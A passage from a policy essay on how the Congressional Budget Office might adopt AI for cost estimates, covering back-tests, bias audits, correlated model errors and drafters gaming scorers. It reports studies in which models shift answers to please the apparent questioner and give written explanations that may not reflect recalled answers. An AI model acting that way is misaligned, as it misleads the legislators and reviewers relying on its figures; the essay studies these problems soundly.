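real errors flagged: 975 × 5% × 80% = 39

sound estimates flagged: 975 × 95% × 10% ≈ 93

Analysts would investigate 132 warnings to find 39 errors, and another 10 errors would go undetected. Checking the warnings would probably be worthwhile if each took an hour, but not if each took a week.

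A greater danger is that reviewers will check less carefully. Suppose they catch 70% of errors without the program, but only 30% once they know it has checked the estimate. Even if the program catches half of the errors they miss, 35% of all errors will remain, compared with 30% before CBO bought it. CBO could test for this by putting deliberate mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

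Outsiders could use the same method on published estimates. A minority member's staff might check every score due for a vote that week, which they could not do by hand. They would find inconsistencies more easily than bad assumptions, because CBO cannot publish much of the data behind its assumptions. Language models also tend to learn from the same published research as CBO's economists, so they may miss errors that most specialists share.

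This seems the safest of the three ways for CBO to start using AI, because a person remains responsible for every figure. But it would reduce the backlog less than the other two, since analysts would still write all the estimates and would also have to investigate warnings.

### The Congressional Research Service's trial

A language model would have to understand a bill before it could do any job for CBO. The Congressional Research Service, which provides non-partisan research to Congress, tested a similar ability by trying six AI models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*.

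That is a very poor result, but the models may have summarized far more than 3% of the bills accurately and failed mostly on relevance or tone. The service judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. If a summary had to pass on all four, and the models met each standard 40% of the time independently of the others, only 2.6% would pass. A failure rate for each standard would be much more useful to CBO than the combined figure, because an estimate depends on reading the bill accurately, not on how well the summary is written.

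The trial also provides little evidence about current systems. AI models improved a great deal over those two years, so some of the six were probably well out of date by the time Donfried testified. The service tested how well the models summarised bills, and estimating what a bill would cost is a separate task. A model that wrote clumsy summaries might still pick out the right tax rate.

The service still plans to test AI tools in the 2027 fiscal year, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and a Google product. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists. Only 12 people write the summaries, and members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, or nearly 1,200 for each person.

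The Library of Congress, which includes the research service, wants another $5.4 million for a secure AI platform. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reported that Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian, told senators that staff needed one to use confidential data and to train models on the library's own material. He offered to develop a platform that could serve all of Congress. CBO has similar concerns about confidentiality, so sharing a platform might be cheaper than building its own. But a shared platform would also have to hide each party's drafts from the other and CBO's tax data from both.

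### AI in the drafting of bills

Congressional staff are using AI to write the bills that CBO scores. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, proposed $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts with help from a tool that Jodey Arrington called the "Byrd Bot". It searches documents and drafts text meant to comply with the Byrd rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool does not estimate costs, so it cannot establish whether a committee has met its target. It also cannot settle whether a provision's effect on the budget is merely incidental, a question on which the Senate parliamentarian still advises.

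Such a tool could still change how parties prepare for reconciliation. Drafters already revise provisions until they fit the rules, and AI would let them try hundreds of wordings instead of a handful. Some of those wordings might comply with the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose. The parliamentarian and the minority's staff would have more text to examine in the same few days before a vote.

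Other AI drafts are creating extra work for the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) relays a Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spent more time fixing AI-written bills than they would have spent writing them from scratch. This is an anonymous impression, not a measurement, but the lawyers were already busy before the AI drafts arrived. In the 2023–2024 Congress, they prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for every one that House members introduced. The office has 59% more lawyers than in the 2019–2020 Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% have served for less than ten years.

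Mistakes that these lawyers miss can reach CBO. CBO lists broad legislative language as one of six common sources of uncertainty in its estimates. An analyst who cannot tell what a clause means has to guess or ask the drafters, who may not know either if they relied on AI.

Faster drafting could also lengthen the queue that Swagel hopes AI will shorten. The number of formal estimates might not rise much, because CBO must score mainly the bills that committees approve, and committees have limited meeting time. Requests for preliminary figures have no such limit. A member's office that once sent CBO two versions of a tax credit could now send twenty, and CBO would have to decide which of them deserved an analyst's time.

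## What AI scores would need to earn the same trust

Members of Congress had reason to accept CBO's figures because CBO had a forecasting record, had embarrassed presidents of both parties, used methods that outsiders could criticise, and had a director who answered for mistakes. An AI tool would start with none of these advantages, even if it cleared the whole scoring backlog. It could acquire some of them faster than CBO did, but it may never acquire others.

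### Back-tests that measure memory

The quickest way to give an AI tool a track record would be a back-test, in which it scores old bills and researchers compare its scores with what happened. But if the model's training data included CBO's scores or news about the results, the test could measure recall rather than forecasting ability.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had memorized descriptions of bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. They gave it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions and asked for the rest. It completed 344 word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction. Those counts probably understate the problem, because a model can benefit from a text in its training data without being able to recite it.

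They also asked GPT-4o which bills had passed. Its answers were right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% of the time for the House and 94.0% for the Senate. A back-test therefore needs a simple rule to compare the model with, as well as clean data.

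In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for this kind of memory in economic forecasts. They give a model the same statistics twice, with the same instruction to ignore later events, and change only the supposed forecast date, setting it once in the past and once well after the model's release. A model that relied only on the statistics would give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. A model can also memorise an outcome without using it in a forecast, so *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately for memorisation and for its use in forecasts.

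### Forecasts made before the result exists

A dated forecast avoids the problem. The tool makes its estimate before anyone knows the result, and someone stores the estimate, the date, the model version and the inputs where nobody can change them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested four language models with web search for six months on 16 American economic statistics, including growth, inflation and unemployment. Each model made a new estimate every hour until the official figure was published. The researchers weighted each statistic by how strongly the stock market usually reacts to it. On that measure, the best model, GPT-5, tied with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. The other three did somewhat worse, and most of the models' average shortfall came from consumer prices and retail sales. When the researchers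 let a model continue for five days after publication, its estimates jumped to the official number, which shows how misleading a test run after publication would have been.

This is decent evidence that language models can make useful short-range forecasts, but those results arrived within weeks, while the results of a new law take years. A scorekeeper could get some evidence sooner by having the tool forecast intermediate results, such as how many people will enrol in the first year or how many cars will qualify for a credit. If the tool came closer than CBO on 60% of these forecasts, the scorekeeper would need roughly 200 independent results to be fairly confident that this was more than luck.

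Checking the tool's scores against CBO's, instead of waiting for actual results, would show only whether the tool can imitate CBO, including its mistakes. A tool that repeated CBO's first estimate of $14 billion for the 2022 electric car credits would have passed this test perfectly, although that figure was far too low. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem when they used one AI model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

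CBO could run a cleaner test of how well a tool imitates its work by using the many preliminary estimates it gives committees in confidence. Ludwig and colleagues point out that unpublished documents cannot be in a model's training data. Running the tool on the drafts behind those estimates, on CBO's own computers, would show how often it misreads a clause or uses the wrong baseline. It would show little about whether the tool predicts behaviour well.

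Even a good record of dated forecasts may not stay useful. CBO's analysts leave one at a time and train their successors, so its record from ten years ago is still some guide to its work today. A company can replace an AI model within months. Nobody can test the new version fairly on the old forecasts, because its training data may include the results. A scorekeeper would have to choose between an old model with a record and a newer one that is probably better but has none.

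### Swapping the party labels

CBO gained trust by publishing findings that hurt the party its director was associated with. An AI tool has no party, and its developer could adjust it until it criticised both sides equally, so unwelcome findings would be weaker evidence of impartiality. But researchers can test an AI tool for bias in ways they could hardly test an analyst.

They would take a set of bills and make two copies of each, identical except that one names a Republican sponsor and the other a Democrat. The tool would score every copy in a fresh session, with no record of the other. An impartial tool's scores would differ between the copies only by chance. If its answers vary by 5% from run to run and the researchers use 200 bills, the average difference between the two sets has a standard error of:

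5% × √(2 ÷ 200) = 0.5%

The test could therefore detect a fairly small preference for one party. An analyst who received the same bill twice would simply recognise it.

A tool could pass this test and still favour one party. Suppose it understates the cost of every tax cut by 10% and overstates the cost of every spending programme by 10%. Changing the sponsor would not change its scores, but Republican bills would look cheaper overall because Republicans propose more tax cuts. Researchers could look for this bias by comparing the tool's forecasts with results, separately for each kind of policy.

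The wording of a bill can also reveal who wrote it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal calculations of a small language model as it processed 190,491 tweets from members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier could tell which was which about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing that partisan signal changed what the model wrote. The signal is probably weaker in bills, because legal text is far less partisan than tweets, but deleting the sponsor's name would not remove it.

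An AI's score for a bill may depend as much on who requests it as on who wrote the bill. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions to six models and found that 70–77% of the answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. These were questions of opinion, and a cost estimate leaves less room to please the person asking. Still, a scorekeeper should remove the committee's name from every request, and an audit should vary who appears to be asking.

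The result of a bias test can also depend on the kind of test used. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler 2026) found that language models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire but not when they voted on 48 Swiss referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A scorekeeper with that tendency would pass a label-swap test and still be too pessimistic about every reform. Some critics already make this complaint about CBO. A bias test should therefore use actual cost estimates, because a political questionnaire may give a different result.

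### Reruns and written explanations

An AI score could be more open than a human one in one respect, because anyone with the same model and inputs can change an assumption and rerun the estimate as often as they like. An analyst who estimates a bill a second time still remembers the first attempt.

This works only if the model stays the same. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which the same request to GPT-4o produced different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. They recommend models with published weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, because users can keep a fixed copy. Eliseev and Seleznev note that common software does not guarantee identical answers even from a fixed copy with its random choices turned off. A scorekeeper would have to store the answers as well as the inputs, and report how much the answers vary.

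In applications to finance and politics, Ludwig and colleagues found that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could change the size of an estimated effect, and even whether it was positive or negative. An official could therefore try six wordings and publish the one with the most convenient result. Rerunning that prompt would reproduce the result exactly without revealing the other five attempts, so the record would need to include all six.

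A written explanation is a weaker form of openness, because it may not describe how the model reached its figure. Eliseev and Seleznev asked a model called Kimi-K2 to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate for 15 May 2006, giving it a few statistics from 2005 and telling it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The answer began by saying it used "only information available through 15 May 2002". It then reasoned from the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s to a rate of 5.0%, the actual rate that day. The reasoning is sensible, and the model may have reached the figure that way, but its training data almost certainly included the actual rate, and it could have given the same explanation for a number it remembered.

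A scorekeeper should make an AI tool put its assumptions into a program that reviewers can rerun, and give that program more weight than the tool's written explanation.

### Five tools that make the same mistake

AI tools would make second opinions easy to get. A bill on mineral royalties that no think tank has time to study could have five estimates in an afternoon. Those estimates would add less if the tools made the same mistakes.

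Suppose *k* scorers are each right on average, with an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two scorers' errors is ρ. The variance of their average contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of the average = [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *k*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

The standard error is the square root of this. With five scorers:

correlation of 0.2: σ × √(0.2 + 0.8/5) = 0.60σ

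correlation of 0.8: σ × √(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.92σ

At the lower correlation, adding four scorers removes 40% of the typical error. At the higher correlation, it removes 8%, and even a thousand scorers would remove only about 11%, because averaging cannot reduce the error they share.

Several studies suggest that the correlation is high. Begin, Gho and colleagues measured it on questions with one right and one wrong answer in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). It averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. By their calculation, ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 copies to 40 did not make the group more accurate. They traced much of the correlation to the stage of training that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer, which raised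 it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

Buying models from different companies may not help as much as those figures imply. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more errors. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If that pattern holds for cost estimates, more accurate models could be less useful for checking each other.

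All of these figures come from questions unlike a cost estimate, and most come from older or smaller models. Surprise also accounts for a good deal of Spiro's 0.77. When an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction, even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on which models and questions the comparison includes. The source of a shared error matters little to a legislator, though. If five tools all missed a jump in car sales, their agreement would falsely reassure her whether or not they had copied each other.

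Some evidence, however, suggests that using the same model to check its own estimates can help. Zhao and colleagues also tested a team of agents, all built on one model, in which one agent made an estimate and another checked it. The team did better than the same model working alone and slightly better than the economists' consensus. The trial lasted only two months, so luck could explain some of the improvement, but a second pass may catch careless errors even if it cannot correct a false assumption the agents share.

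Legislatures should count underlying models rather than products, because three companies might sell scoring tools under different names that all run on the same model. A human team, or a microsimulation model with its own data, would probably be a better check on an AI score than a fourth AI tool.

### One hundred versions of the same bill

Committees already revise bills to fit CBO's preliminary figures, but they can try only as many versions as the agency's analysts have time to score. An AI scorer would remove that limit.

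Suppose drafters write 100 versions of a provision that would all cost the same in reality. The AI tool is right on average, but its errors vary with the wording and are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10 billion. On average, the lowest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or $25 billion, below the true cost. This can happen without dishonesty, because the drafters may sincerely believe they have found a better design.

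The assumption of independence makes this close to a worst case. If the errors on any two versions have a correlation of 0.8, because most of the error comes from a forecast that all the versions share, the expected gain falls to:

2.5 × √(1 − 0.8) × $10 billion ≈ $11 billion

Limiting queries would help less than one might expect. If staff made 10 attempts instead of 100, and the errors were again independent, the lowest score would still be about $15 billion too low. A limit would also be hard to enforce if staff could get the same model elsewhere.

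It would be more useful for the drafting tool to log every version, so that a reviewer could see which wording changes had lowered the score and ask whether they would also lower the cost. The log would also reveal which cuts a party had considered, so the committee would want to keep it confidential. If the committee published only the number of attempts, other members could still use it to judge how suspicious to be of the score.

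The strongest protection is to have a different scorer produce the final estimate. If the wording that skews the drafting tool's estimate does not systematically affect the final scorer's, the $25 billion advantage disappears on average. If the two scorers' errors on each wording have a correlation of 0.8, about $20 billion remains. A final scorer built on the same model as the drafting tool would therefore offer little protection. An analyst who knows what the provision is for would offer much more, and so would a program that scored many paraphrases of the bill and averaged the results.

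Publishing the official scoring tool would let critics test it, but it would also let drafters query their own copy thousands of times without leaving a log. The best compromise is probably to publish the assumptions and the calculating program before the vote, and the AI model's instructions afterwards. Members could then dispute the inputs before voting, and drafters would not have a full copy of the tool to practise on.

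### Who signs, explains and resigns

An AI model cannot be held accountable the way the head of a budget office can. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned after it released its forecast early. CBO's director testifies to committees and sends them written answers, and either chamber can remove him. An AI model's developer could answer technical questions, but a company that sells software to Congress has an interest in keeping its customers and has not sworn to be nonpartisan.

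When the Congressional Research Service's trial of AI summaries fell short, members of Congress could question the person in charge of it. Karen Donfried, the service's director, told a House committee that most of the results had not met its standards and that it had to keep a "highly skilled human in the loop", FedScoop reported. At the same hearing, Morgan Griffith, the Republican who had tried to abolish CBO's costing division in 2017, said he worried about partisan answers from chatbots.

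A day earlier, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had said that most congressional staff use AI, after a summary of one of her amendments reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. A member's name was on the document, but apparently nobody had read it carefully. The same could happen to a cost estimate if the official who signs it has no time to check it.

An official's signature on an AI score would be meaningful only if the official could explain the main assumptions without the tool's help and could reject the figure. Spending two hours on each of CBO's 975 annual estimates would take one person a full working year, so CBO would have to divide the work among people who know the programmes, the same people whose time AI is supposed to save. Scores that somebody can answer for will therefore take longer and cost more than scores produced by AI alone.

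### Whether competition would help

Some people think CBO's position as the only official scorekeeper for spending is itself the problem. RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026) summarises a Washington Post opinion piece of 27 November. The piece welcomed AI-powered budget scoring, saying that more competition for CBO would benefit both it and Congress. Open the Books also wants taxpayers to have an alternative to CBO's scores.

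With competition, a rival estimate might arrive while CBO's was still in the queue, and a minority member with no influence over a committee could get a figure for her own bill. If a rival got a very different answer, CBO would have a reason to publish more of its method. *A Good Start* supports outside checking for this purpose but also favors keeping the official offices, arguing that CBO and JCT play an essential part in restraining deficits and need broad public confidence to do it.

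The argument against competition among scorekeepers predates AI. Philip Joyce, CBO's historian, has described how estimates before 1974 tended to follow the president's preferences. One chairman complained to Dan Crippen that he could choose his restaurant but not his scorekeeper. Cheap AI scores would give him hundreds of scorekeepers to choose from.

Each party could get the number it wanted even if none of the tools were biased. Suppose five tools score the same bill, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $10 billion. On average, the lowest score will be $23 billion below the highest. The bill's supporters would quote the lowest score and its opponents the highest, and both could truthfully say that their figure came from an impartial program. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the gap would shrink to about $10 billion, but the tools would then be poor checks on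 each other.

Each argument is right about a different use of a rival score. Rival scores do little harm when they are used to criticize the official one, and a large gap between the two shows members where to look. They become dangerous when they can replace the official score under the budget rules, as they could under H.R. 2524, the bill to let committees hire accounting firms. AI would make replacement scores far cheaper to produce. Congress could get most of the benefit of competition and avoid most of the harm by letting anyone publish a score but requiring all bills to use the same official scorekeeper, chosen before anyone sees the estimates.

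### A staged adoption

A scorekeeper could introduce AI in reversible steps. Some of these steps have precedents, though none of the precedents involves an AI system producing official cost estimates.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A private trial, with results reported to Congress | Precedent: the Congressional Research Service's trial of bill summaries |
| A parallel run beside the official estimates | Partial precedent: Zhao and colleagues' live forecasts |
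| A search for errors in analysts' drafts | Inference |
| Limited use for routine bills, under a named official | Partial precedent: the OBR certifies costings that departments draft |
| Regular outside review | Precedent: the statutory reviews of the OBR |
| A new parallel run whenever the model changes | Inference |

In the parallel run, the tool would get the same text and data as CBO's analysts, and someone outside the team would store its estimate before the analysts finished theirs. A six-month run would cover nearly 500 bills. Where the two figures differed a lot, a reviewer who did not know which was which would find out why. If the tool or the analysts had misread a clause, that would count as their error, but a disagreement about how people would respond to a bill would stay open until there were results to compare. CBO should publish the AI figures only after Congress has voted.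 If they came out during the debate, one side would quote them, and the trial would affect the debate.

The error search could begin during the parallel run, along with the planted mistakes that would show whether reviewers were becoming careless.

Limited use of AI scores should start with bills that resemble many earlier ones, such as small changes to programmes with good records. It should exclude reconciliation bills, where a small error can decide whether a provision survives, and new uncapped subsidies, where even experienced analysts have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. The OBR's certification of departments' costings is a useful model for the rest, although CBO's staff could miss a language model's mistakes, as the OBR's staff may miss a department's.

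The last step would be the hardest to keep to. AI companies release new models every few months, and each would have better test results but no record of scoring bills. A scorekeeper that started a new parallel run each time would often be using a model its own staff considered out of date, but if it switched at once, it would be asking Congress to trust the new model because of the old one's record.
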